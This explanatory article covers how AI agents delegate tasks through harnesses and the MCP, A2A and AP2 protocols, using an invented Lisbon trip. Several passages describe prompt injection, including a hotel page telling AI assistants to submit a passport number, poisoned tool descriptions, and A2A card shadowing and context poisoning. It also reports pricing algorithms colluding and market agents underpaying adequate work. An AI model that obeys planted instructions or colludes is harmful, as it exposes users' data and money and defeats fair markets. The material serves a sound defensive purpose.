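# How AI agents delegate tasks and talk to one another on shared platforms, and how their coordination fails

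## What does it mean for one AI agent to delegate work to another?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can plan, act through tools and read the results. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent continues until the job is done or something halts it. Agents now write programs, search the web, draft documents and buy things, and they increasingly give part of the work to other agents. Engineers call the result a multi-agent system, whether it consists of a few copies of one model inside a single company's product or agents from different firms negotiating a price.

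Many of the problems that can arise when AI agents delegate work also occur in human organisations, where instructions lose detail as they are passed down and contractors have their own interests. Other problems come from the way agents work.

### The loop and the software around it

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces more text. The surrounding software, often called the harness, does everything else. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a program that sends email, with a note on how to use each. The model writes a plan and then a request to use one of the tools. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then revises its plan if necessary and requests another tool, repeating the cycle of planning, acting and observing.

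*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation to Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, which can inspect files, execute commands and create or change documents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that such agents can work alone for minutes or hours. According to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), the person who sets up an agent supplies a goal, a procedure for reaching it, and the tools or information the work requires.

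The harness also manages memory. At each step, the model's only record of earlier steps is the text the harness gives it, and the maximum length of that text is called the context window. On a long job, the harness may save notes to a file and fetch them later, or replace older text with a summary. The model then continues without any details the summary leaves out.

The loop has a security weakness too. The user's instructions, a web page and an incoming email all reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from material it should only read. In an attack called prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent takes it for an instruction. For example, a dishonest hotel could hide a line on its website telling visiting AI assistants to submit the guest's passport number before asking for a price. *Intelligent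 AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, connects such tricks with an older computer security problem called the "confused deputy", in which an outsider fools a program into misusing its valid credentials. Messages between agents are also text, so an agent that has taken in a planted instruction can pass it to the next one in an ordinary-looking reply.

### What passes in a handover

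Delegation, as Tomašev and colleagues use the word, involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task. A program that cuts a long document into ten pieces and sends each to a copy of the same model for translation has done little more than split the task. In delegation, the delegatee, the party that takes on the task, gains the right to make certain decisions and use certain resources, and somebody has to answer for the outcome. The delegator, the party that hands the task over, has to weigh the risk, find a delegatee that can do the job, watch its progress and step in if things go badly.

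The authority a delegator gives a delegatee varies widely. The delegator can prescribe every step of a narrow task, or state an objective and leave the delegatee to work out the rest. It can also let the delegatee choose others to do the work, which creates a delegation chain.

In an invented example, a traveller has to be in Lisbon by noon on a Saturday for her sister's wedding at two. She asks her AI assistant to arrange the trip for no more than €900. The assistant engages an AI travel agent run by a travel company, which engages a booking agent that sells airline seats.

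| Step | Goal | Permissions | Data | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller to assistant | Reach Lisbon by noon on Saturday, return on Sunday | Read her email and calendar, pay by card | Her whole mailbox, including a passport scan | Up to €900 |
| Assistant to travel agent | Flights and a hotel, Saturday to Sunday | Make reservations in her name | Name, dates, passport number | Up to €900 |
| Travel agent to booking agent | Cheapest return flight on those dates | Issue one ticket | Name, dates, passport number | The fare |

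By the second row, the assistant has shortened "by noon on Saturday" to "Saturday", dropping the condition that mattered most to the traveller. The booking agent then buys a non-refundable ticket on a flight that lands at nine in the evening. Each message after the first looked reasonable, and the booking agent did exactly what it was asked.

Tomašev and colleagues explain this sort of loss with a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking. The zone is wide for current AI systems, which generally comply unless a request breaks one of their safety rules. Small misunderstandings can then pass down a long chain, with each agent acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". Models also tend to agree with whoever is instructing them, so they are less likely to question an odd request. The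 paper proposes building agents that recognise when a permitted request is too ambiguous, and then query it or ask a human. These agents would need to be selective, since one that queried everything would be of little use. In the Lisbon case, the proposal would help only if some agent noticed that an arrival time was missing.

When an agent passes permissions to another, the danger is usually that it passes too many. The assistant can read the traveller's whole mailbox, but the booking agent doesn't need to. If the assistant shared its own login, a successful attack on the booking agent could expose years of private emails. Tomašev and colleagues want each party to pass on only the permissions the sub-task requires, a rule they call privilege attenuation. They would also limit what the recipient may do with those permissions, for instance by letting it read certain records but change nothing.

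Sharing data involves a harder trade-off, because a delegatee that knows more can often do better work but can also leak more. Here the assistant could have avoided the trade-off by sending the noon deadline and leaving out the wedding. But it would have had to judge which facts mattered, and following a general rule such as "share as little as possible" might have led it to omit the deadline too.

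Mistakes are hard to undo once an agent has spent money. The traveller can discard a draft itinerary but cannot get a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter safeguards on irreversible steps like this. They also ask how easily the delegator can check the result. An agent can check an arrival time in a second, provided it still has the deadline. No automatic test can settle whether the hotel is "charming", because that is a matter of taste.

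It can also become unclear who did what. The assistant has an arrangement with the travel agent but not with the booking agent, and the travel company may not want to reveal its supplier to a client. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the middle agent monitor the last one and send a cryptographically signed report up the chain. The assistant would then be relying on the travel agent's ability to supervise, which someone also has to check.

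### Orchestrators and peers

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to subagents, which carry them out under its direction. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives two early examples from the company Anthropic. Claude Research coordinated several copies of the Claude model, with separate roles for searching and for handling citations, and Claude Code passed pieces of programming work to subagents. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers still set many of the roles in Claude Research by hand, and even the number of subagents to start. Epoch AI expected developers to replace such arrangements with models trained to make those choices.

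A subagent typically works in its own context. *The Harness Effect* (July 2026) describes a design in which the subagent explores freely and sends back a summary of limited length, so the orchestrator doesn't have to process everything the subagent read. This saves money, but the summary is another place where a noon deadline can get lost. In the paper's tests, giving models below a certain level of ability the option to delegate mostly produced failures. The two strongest models scored 0.86 and 0.85 for reliability when using subagents, while the fast, cheaper models scored between 0.42 and 0.45.

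Peer agents have no authority over one another. Often they also have different principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf they act. Engineers also use "peer" more loosely. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) calls three copies of one agent a "network of peers" when they run on the same machine and can broadcast messages to each other. These copies all work for the same people, so they have nothing to bargain about.

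A traveller's assistant works for the traveller, but the travel agent it delegates to works for a company that may earn more when she stays at one hotel than at another. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which the party doing the work has different aims from the party that wants it done and may withhold information. An orchestrator can cancel a subagent's task or start again with a new subagent, but the assistant can only ask, negotiate or go to another agent. Real delegation chains are likely to mix the two arrangements, since the travel agent may be the assistant's peer while also directing a dozen subagents inside its own company.

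### One owner, shared rules, or strangers

How much control anyone has over delegated work depends largely on who runs the agents. If one organisation runs the assistant, the travel agent and the booking agent, it writes all their instructions, can read every message between them, and can shut them all down. If the deadline was lost, its engineers could find out where.

Now suppose three companies run the agents under common rules. A contract might specify who refunds a wrong ticket. The companies might also use the same technical standards, such as MCP (the Model Context Protocol), which connects agents to tools and data, and A2A (the Agent2Agent protocol), which lets one agent find another and give it a task. Each company normally sees only its own records, so the companies have to cooperate to trace the error.

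On the open internet, the two agents may have no contract and no shared history. The assistant finds a travel agent that claims to be good and cheap, and it has to decide whether to believe the claim.

Tomašev and colleagues describe four options for an agent with a job to do. It can do the work itself, use a subagent whose abilities it knows, go to an outside agent it already trusts, or try one it has never dealt with. These options require different amounts of negotiation and checking. For a short task with little at stake, that effort can outweigh the value of the task, in which case the agent should do the work itself.

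### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the most widely used classification of failures between agents. It sorts them by whether we want the agents to cooperate and by how far their objectives overlap.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't work together. For example, two drivers may both want to let an ambulance through but fail to clear a path because one pulls to the right and the other to the left. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, one trained on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones. Either convention works when both drivers follow it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special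 training.

Conflict arises when agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. For example, an assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where we want them to compete. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which Hammond and colleagues take as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high.

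The paper predicts that miscoordination will ease as models get better at communicating. It is less optimistic about conflict and collusion, because the agents' own objectives lead them towards these outcomes and greater ability may make the problems worse.

The survey also lists seven risk factors that can cause these failures. Agents hold private information, and they may be unable to make credible promises or to trust one another. A small change in one agent or connection can alter the behaviour of a whole network. Training and market competition can favour agents with undesirable traits, and agents that keep adapting to each other can get into feedback loops. A group may acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has. Connecting agents also gives attackers new ways to attack them. The late flight to Lisbon fits these risk factors better than any of the three headings, because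 nobody's objectives caused it. An error spread along the chain, which the survey treats as a network effect.

### How common agent-to-agent work is

In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare. Surveys since then show their use growing fast among large companies. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) covers 204 leaders of American organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. In April and May 2026, 18% reported orchestrating multiple agents across workflows, up from 9% a quarter earlier. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) gives a figure of 25% for multi-agent systems in the third quarter, and reports that 62% of companies of that size were deploying or developing agents of some kind. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui,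 2026), a separate survey, found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 22% from smaller ones.

Individuals also run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found in June 2026 that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents working simultaneously at some point each week. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) quotes a figure of 28.6% for OpenAI workers who regularly oversaw five or more. In those cases a person may be doing all the delegating. The company surveys do not separate agents that work only within one company from agents that deal with outsiders, so how often one firm's agent delegates work to an outsider's agent is still unknown.

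## Which protocols let agents use tools, find one another, hand over tasks and pay?

The trip to Lisbon depends on connections between software from several companies. The travel agent has to search airline timetables, the assistant has to find the travel agent and give it the job, and money has to reach the airline. Developers can write separate code for each connection, but they have to start again with every new supplier. A protocol is a published set of rules for what messages look like and how each side should respond. Any two programs that follow it can work together.

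Agents use MCP to work with tools and A2A to deal with one another. A newer protocol, AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol), records what a buyer has authorised an agent to purchase. Arranging a single trip can involve all three.

### Using tools through MCP

Without tools, a model can only suggest steps. The user must then carry them out, for example by opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Anthropic created MCP so that AI applications could take such steps themselves.

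The protocol divides the software into a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program or a coding agent. A server is a program that offers tools, such as an airline's flight search, and can run on the user's computer or a remote one. Each client runs inside the host and manages the connection to one server, so a host that uses five servers runs five clients.

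The official rules for tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describe an exchange that runs like this:

1. The client sends the server a request called `tools/list`.
2. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs the tool needs. An airline might offer `search_flights`, which needs two airports and a date.
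3. The host places these entries in the model's context, next to the user's request. The model sees the descriptions but not the code behind them.
4. If the model decides to use a tool, it writes the tool's name and the inputs. The client sends them to the server as a `tools/call` request.
5. The server runs the search and returns the result, usually as text, which the client passes to the model.

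Servers can return errors as text too. In one of the specification's examples, the server rejects a departure date in the past and includes today's date in the error message, so the model can correct its request and try again.

The model chooses a tool by reading its description, so a dishonest server can use the description for prompt injection. The specification requires clients to distrust a server's annotations, which are notes on how a tool behaves, unless they trust the server. It recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it doesn't prescribe how to ask for approval. A company can therefore let its agent make hundreds of calls without showing them to anyone.

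The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, removed sessions. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could track the client with a session number. Now every request carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any of a company's machines can answer it. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes this as one of the changes developers had requested most, because it makes large services easier to run.

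The change also gives the model more to keep track of. If a server needs to remember a shopping basket, it returns a basket number, and the model has to include that number in later calls. The maintainers found that this worked better than hidden session data, because the model can see the number and carry it from one tool to another. But an agent could pass the number to someone who shouldn't have it. The specification therefore advises servers that require a login to check the caller's permissions on every call, rather than treat knowing the number as permission.

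### The agent card

A travel company could offer its agent as an MCP tool. But the A2A project's introduction, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, says the protocol is meant to let agents work together "as agents, not just as tools". An A2A agent can ask questions, decline a job or work on it for days. The difference has narrowed because MCP tools can now ask for missing information during a call, and an MCP extension supports long-running tasks.

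A2A begins with the agent card, a machine-readable file that lists an agent's skills, its address and how to log in to it. The official *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every card to include a name, a description, a version number, the formats the agent accepts and at least one address. Each skill has its own description and keywords, and often a few sample requests. An agent may also keep a fuller card for clients that have logged in.

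A client usually finds a card at a fixed path on the owner's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. It can also search a catalogue of agents, or a developer can give it the card's address directly. There is no standard catalogue (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*, part 2), so an assistant that doesn't already know about the travel company needs some other way to find it. A2A also doesn't include auctions or bids that would let agents compete for the job.

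The owner can also sign the card, which lets a client detect tampering. Because the same card can be written in many ways, the owner's software puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. It then uses a secret key to calculate a signature from that text and adds it to the card. The client recreates the standard text, obtains the matching public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed even one character of the agent's address, the check fails. Signing is optional, and the specification only recommends that clients check a signature before trusting a card.

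### Messages, tasks and artifacts

In A2A, the delegator is the client and the delegatee is the server, or remote agent. The client starts by sending a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. The remote agent may answer a simple question directly. For longer work, it opens a task with its own ID, and every later message about the task includes that ID.

| State of the task | Meaning |
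|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task |
| Working | The agent is doing the task |
| Input required | The agent has paused because it needs more information |
| Authorisation required | The agent has paused because it needs a login or someone's approval |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully |
| Failed | The task has ended with an error |
| Cancelled | The task has stopped before it was complete |
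| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task |

A ninth state, "unspecified", covers tasks whose condition is unknown. A task that has completed, failed, or been cancelled or rejected can't restart, so the client has to open a new one.

A2A calls the product of a task, such as a report or an itinerary, an artifact. Under the A2A specification, agents should deliver results as artifacts rather than messages, because a client that loses its connection may miss some messages. Clients can follow a task by checking its state periodically or by streaming, which means keeping a connection open and receiving updates as they happen. For a job that takes hours, the client can instead give the remote agent a web address where it can send notifications.

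A client can ask the remote agent to cancel a task, but the agent may be unable to stop or may already have finished. Cancelling also doesn't undo anything the agent has already done, such as buying a ticket.

The "authorisation required" state can pass along a delegation chain. If the booking agent needs access to the traveller's frequent-flyer account, it can pause and ask the travel agent, which can pause its own task and ask the assistant, which can ask the traveller. The specification recommends that she then give the login directly to the agent that needs it. If she sent it back through the chain in ordinary messages, every agent on the way could read it.

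### One exchange from start to finish

In this invented exchange, the assistant acts as the planner and needs only a flight. This time it passes on the noon deadline.

| Step | Content, simplified | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads the card | Skill: "Books flights in Europe." Login: required | The assistant's model decides that the skill fits the job |
| Assistant sends a message | "Return flight to Lisbon for one person, arriving by noon on Saturday, back on Sunday, no more than €900" | The travel agent opens task 71 and starts work |
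| Travel agent updates the task | Task 71, input required: "Which airport will she leave from?" | The task pauses |
| Assistant sends a message | Task 71: "Dublin" | The number connects the answer to the task, and work resumes |
| Travel agent calls a tool through MCP | `search_flights`, Dublin to Lisbon, Saturday | The airline's server returns two flights, landing at 10:40 and 21:00 |
| Travel agent sends an artifact | Task 71, completed: itinerary, landing at 10:40, €240 | The assistant checks the arrival time and tells the traveller |

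The tool call takes place inside the travel agent's own system. It isn't visible to the assistant, and A2A has no rules about it. The travel agent could also have used A2A to give the booking to another agent, and that wouldn't necessarily have been visible to the assistant either.

The travel agent asked about the airport because it couldn't search without one. If the deadline had been left out again, the agent could still have searched, so it would have had no such reason to ask. It could have booked the late flight and marked the task as completed without breaking any of A2A's rules.

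### Who controls the standards

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, on 23 June. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as the other founding companies. IBM merged its rival protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol, into A2A in August 2025.

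The first stable version, A2A 1.0, followed on 12 March 2026. It changed so many names and formats that most guides from 2025, including Ghumare's own, are now wrong in their details, as Ghumare notes in the first part of the builder's guide. Agents that serve older clients have to support both versions.

MCP took a similar route. Anthropic released it in November 2024, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'*, and ran the project for its first year. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) explains that the company gave MCP in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with Block and OpenAI within the Linux Foundation. A2A joined the same foundation on 17 August 2026.

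These transfers matter because many of the companies that use the protocols compete with each other, and a company that builds its products on a rival's protocol has to worry that the rival will change it. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that A2A's supporters would not stay together if any one of them controlled it. The foundation has an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable.

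### Recording what a buyer authorised

Online payment systems are generally designed for a person to click "buy". When an agent makes the purchase, the shop may have little evidence that the customer agreed to it. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its login standards, writes that current systems offer limited support for delegating authority to software or proving what a user intended.

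Google designed AP2 to supply that evidence through mandates, which are digital documents the buyer signs with a cryptographic key. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two linked kinds of mandate, each with a matching receipt. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that process the payment. Either side can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. AP2 leaves product catalogues and changes to the basket to other protocols.

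Version 0.2 also lets an agent buy something while the buyer is away. The buyer first signs an "open" mandate that sets conditions for the purchase. Once the agent has chosen something, a "closed" mandate ties the authorisation to that transaction.

The traveller could sign an open mandate for a return flight to Lisbon costing no more than €900 and let the agent buy the ticket while she sleeps. If the agent tried to buy one for €1,100, the merchant or payment company would have grounds to refuse because the price would exceed the mandate's limit. A €240 ticket for the late flight would satisfy the mandate unless she had included the noon deadline. AP2 can therefore show what she authorised, but somebody still has to turn what she wants into the right conditions.

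Google gave AP2, its protocol for agent payments, to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026 (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

### Why A2A keeps agents opaque, and the security objection

An A2A client can access the remote agent's card, messages, task state and artifacts, but not its model, memory, tools or plan. The A2A specification makes this limit a guiding principle so that agents from different companies can cooperate without sharing how they work internally. There is also a commercial reason, since a travel company may want to sell its agent's services without revealing its suppliers, its customers' data or the instructions it spent months refining.

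Security researchers have concentrated on the agent card, a file written by the other party that a client has to rely on heavily because it can't look inside the other agent. According to Ghumare, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, listed fake cards and weak checks on a server's identity among the leading threats to A2A. The security company Palo Alto Networks described two attacks. In "shadowing", an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so the work goes to the attacker. In "context poisoning", an attacker puts instructions for the client's model in the card's descriptions or sample requests, which the model reads while deciding whether to use the agent.

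Signatures can prevent shadowing if the client knows whose key to expect, but not context poisoning by the card's real owner, since a malicious company can sign a malicious card. So the client has to treat a card's text as untrusted even if the card is signed.

Neither attack proves that opacity was the wrong choice. Attackers could forge cards even if honest agents published all their plans, and few companies would join a system that required them to publish those plans. But opacity does make failures harder to investigate, because the tool calls that might explain a mistake are in another company's logs. The travel company could agree by contract to share those logs, but A2A doesn't require it to.

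### What the protocols leave undecided

A travel agent that has never booked a hotel can list hotel booking as a skill on its A2A card, sign the card and pass every check in the specification. The signature shows only that the holder of a certain key approved the card. The client still has to decide whether the key belongs to the company it has in mind and whether that company is any good. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) is therefore accurate only in a narrow sense when it describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026) makes a similar point about permissions, noting that a card doesn't settle which agents a company should let its own agents contact.

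The protocols also don't include a check on the quality of the work. The remote agent itself marks a task "completed", and no outside party has to confirm it. MCP lets a client check that a result has the right structure, for example that the price is a number, but not that the price is correct. If quality matters, the delegator needs its own test or someone else's.

A2A doesn't determine who refunds the traveller if the ticket is wrong. AP2's mandates may help to establish what she authorised, but who bears the loss depends on contracts, payment rules and the courts. If the travel agent has passed the job to another company without telling her, she may not know whom to complain to.

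Passing on permissions is harder still. The A2A specification requires each agent to check what its callers may access, but lets the agent's operator decide the rules. It recommends tying a credential to the agent that asked for it, so that agents in the middle of a chain can't use it. But A2A doesn't limit what the booking agent can do in the frequent-flyer account once it holds a valid credential. The airline would have to restrict the credential, for instance by letting the booking agent read the membership number but not spend the points. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party pass on only the permissions the sub-task needs, but developers have to add that rule themselves.

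A2A's creators acknowledged some of these gaps as early as June 2025, when Surapaneni and colleagues listed trustworthy agent identity, delegated authority, security and reputation as subjects for further standards.

### Declared support and measured use

The best-known figures for A2A count the organisations that support it. Support can mean anything from running A2A in a product to agreeing to appear on a list. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation reported more than 150 supporting organisations, up from just over 50 a year earlier, and more than 60 for AP2. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), posted for A2A's first anniversary, gives a lower figure of over 100 technology companies, perhaps because it counts only that kind of organisation.

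Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have built A2A into their cloud platforms. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with agents inside apps, and that the messaging app WeChat is adopting it so that people can start messages and calls through an assistant. These reports don't include how many tasks agents pass to one another. Some companies have been slow to move to the stable version. Documentation from the AI companies Corti and Vectara describes services that still use A2A 0.3. Some developers doubt that they need the protocol. Lin mentions an online discussion in which people asked whether it solved a practical problem or merely added another layer of software.

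Some figures for MCP come closer to measuring actual use. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits in December 2025, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers reported nearly half a billion in July 2026. Automated systems can download the same software repeatedly, so a fivefold increase in downloads doesn't mean five times as many agents. The July announcement also included a more direct measure from Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Honeycomb said that agents were making nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

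AP2 is at a much earlier stage. Lumar, a company that audits websites, described its adoption in July 2026 as "early pilots" in the guide *AP2*. Outsiders can't easily count AP2's use, because mandates are exchanged only when somebody pays and don't appear on public websites. A2A would be easier to survey, since many agent cards are at the same public path on their owners' sites, but a card shows only that an agent is available for work.

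## How do agents advertise tasks, bid for them and choose who does the work?

A2A lets the traveller's assistant give a job to a travel agent, but it has no auctions or bids. If twenty travel agents could do the job, the assistant needs another way to choose one. Computer scientists had a method by 1980, and current proposals still follow its outline. One party announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer picks a winner.

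### The Contract Net Protocol

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of computers that share work without a central controller. The computer that has a task is the manager, and the computer that carries it out is the contractor. Any computer can take either role, and often one manages some tasks while working as a contractor on others.

Smith tried the protocol on a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of its computers had sensors but little processing power, while others could process signals but had no sensors. They found each other in four steps:

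1. A manager announces a task. The announcement briefly describes the work, lists the conditions a bidder must meet (here, a sensor and a position in the right area), states what a bid should contain and sets a deadline.
2. Each sensor computer that meets the conditions compares the announcements it has received. It prefers the nearest manager, and sends that manager a bid giving its own position and the types of sensor it has.
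3. The manager ranks the bids and awards contracts. It wants different kinds of sensor spread across its area, so it may choose several bidders.
4. The contractor does the work and sends a report with the results. It can also send interim reports, and the manager can cancel the contract along with any subcontracts.

A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too and creates a delegation chain. If a contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again. If nobody bids, the manager can ask why, and the others can reply that they are busy, ineligible or giving priority to another task. A manager that already knows the right computer for a task can send it there directly, without bidding.

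The bids in this example contain only a description of equipment and no price, because all the computers worked on one shared problem and had nothing to gain from winning a contract. Each computer decided for itself whether it met the conditions, and the protocol has no step for the manager to check that a bid is true.

This assumption fails most seriously among strangers. A travel company earns money from each job, so it has a reason to exaggerate its agent's abilities. Bids in the Contract Net were also binding, because the programmers wrote the software that way. A stranger's agent can drop a job when a better one comes along, unless its contract sets a large enough penalty. A Contract Net manager could also award a contract before the deadline, as soon as a satisfactory bid arrived. That saved time among cooperating computers, but it rewards the fastest bidder when businesses compete.

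### A framework for delegating to strangers

Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework for delegation between agents that have different owners and can't rely on each other's claims. They haven't built it, and their paper contains no experiments.

The delegator first splits the task until no part is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, a rule the paper calls "contract-first decomposition". For example, "arrange a nice weekend in Lisbon" is too subjective, so the delegator might split it into tasks such as "find a flight that lands by noon on Saturday". The delegator may draft several plans for splitting the job, get cost and time estimates for each, and keep the rejected plans in case the chosen one fails. It also marks any parts that need a person.

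Splitting a task has limits, because the parts can pass their own tests and still not fit together. For example, a traveller who needs to change before a two o'clock wedding may have a flight that lands before noon but a hotel that doesn't open its rooms until three.

The delegator then looks for someone to do each part. Tomašev and colleagues prefer many separate market hubs where delegators advertise tasks and agents or people bid for them. A central register of every agent's skills and past work would be simplest, but they doubt that it could grow large enough. The delegator would check a bidder's skills through digital certificates. The agents use ordinary language, so they could also discuss the job before either side commits to it. A careful travel agent could then ask when the traveller has to arrive.

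The two sides then agree on a contract that specifies the result, how the delegator will verify it and the penalty for failure. The paper suggests writing it as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the payment and releases it when the agreed conditions are met. The contract should also protect the delegatee, for example by compensating it if the delegator cancels. In return, the delegatee would put down a deposit that it could lose in a dispute.

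They also negotiate monitoring before the work starts. The delegator can check only the finished result or follow the work as it happens, which takes more resources but makes sense for long or critical tasks. A delegatee with confidential data could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. These proofs work much better for calculations than for judgements, such as comparing hotels.

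If the delegatee slows down, overspends, stops replying or fails an intermediate check, the delegator can give the work to someone else. The contract might name a backup agent. Otherwise the task returns to auction, and the agent that defaulted may have to pay any increase in price. For example, an agent that had bid €10 would owe €4 if its replacement charged €14.

If a system reassigns tasks too readily, a task could pass back and forth between two barely qualified agents, or one failure could trigger many new auctions. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest waiting periods before new bids and higher fees for frequent reassignment. When a critical step is irreversible, they want the system to stop or call a human instead of automatically trying another agent.

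The delegator should do a task itself when the task is too small to justify this negotiating and checking. The paper calls this threshold a "complexity floor".

### Working out which bid is cheapest

The lowest fee isn't necessarily the best offer. If p is the probability that a bidder succeeds, a delegator can compare offers with a simple formula:

Expected cost = fee + checking cost + (1 − p) × loss from failure

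Suppose the traveller's assistant needs a list of available hotels near the church. If the list turns out to be wrong, the assistant has to start again the next day, when rooms cost €20 more. Checking a list from another agent costs €1. The assistant can also make the list itself for €7, with no separate check.

| Option | Fee or own cost | Checking | Expected loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
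| Bidder A, p = 0.80 | €2 | €1 | 0.20 × €20 = €4 | €7 |
| Bidder B, p = 0.95 | €4 | €1 | 0.05 × €20 = €1 | €6 |
| Assistant does it, p = 0.98 | €7 | €0 | 0.02 × €20 = €0.40 | €7.40 |
| Bidder B, if its true p is 0.75 | €4 | €1 | 0.25 × €20 = €5 | €10 |

B is the best choice if its claimed success rate is accurate and the worst if its real rate is 0.75. A smaller error is enough to change the decision, because B costs more than A once its real rate falls below 0.90.

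The assistant can use the same numbers to work out how much to pay to verify the claim. Suppose it thinks B is equally likely to have a success rate of 0.95 or 0.75. B's expected cost is then €8, so the assistant should choose A at €7, and B loses the job even if it was honest. With a reliable test of B's ability, the assistant would hire B half the time at €6 and A the other half at €7, for an average of €6.50. The test is worth buying if it costs less than €0.50.

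Delegating may not be worthwhile when mistakes are more expensive. If a mistake cost €200, the expected cost would be €11 if the assistant did the work itself, €15 if it delegated to an honest B and €43 if it delegated to A.

### A market in which agents judge each other's work

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes an experimental market that resembles the Contract Net but adds prices and self-interest. It had 25 agents running on five models, mostly small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 Nano. Each agent had a speciality, such as data science or document work. The agents posted tasks, submitted sealed bids with a price and a written plan, and did the work they won. The contract guaranteed the contractor half of its bid. After inspecting the work, the agent that posted the task decided how much of the other half to pay.

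Agents that traded tasks in this market produced better work than agents that each did their own tasks. They also produced 1.58 times as much surplus per completed task, meaning the value of the work minus the cost of computing.

Payment was less reliable. Agents underpaid 14% of the work that the researchers' tests rated as adequate. They could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but for poor work that wasn't a complete failure, payment was only weakly related to quality (a correlation of 0.16). An agent that works for strangers therefore also has reason to be cautious, since a client may not recognise good work or may refuse to pay for it.

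Liu and colleagues also found something like the complexity floor. A contract for a single task didn't earn enough to cover the computing cost of bidding, choosing and evaluating, so they put ten similar tasks into each contract. The threshold depends on the prices they set, but the result suggests that agents will struggle to trade very small jobs one at a time.

Telling agents which family of models a bidder belonged to made them trade much more within their own family. Neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as the researchers had hoped.

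### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, using invented data about Mexican restaurants and contractors. An AI agent represented each customer and each business. The customer's agent searched for businesses and messaged them with questions, the businesses' agents replied with priced offers, and the customer's agent accepted an offer by paying.

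A customer might want crispy flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. The purchase had value only if it met every requirement. The researchers set that value at twice the average price of the items, subtracted what the customer paid, and added up the results for all customers.

The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. When a perfect search tool gave each agent the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Results were worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the commercial models still did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignoring the amenities.

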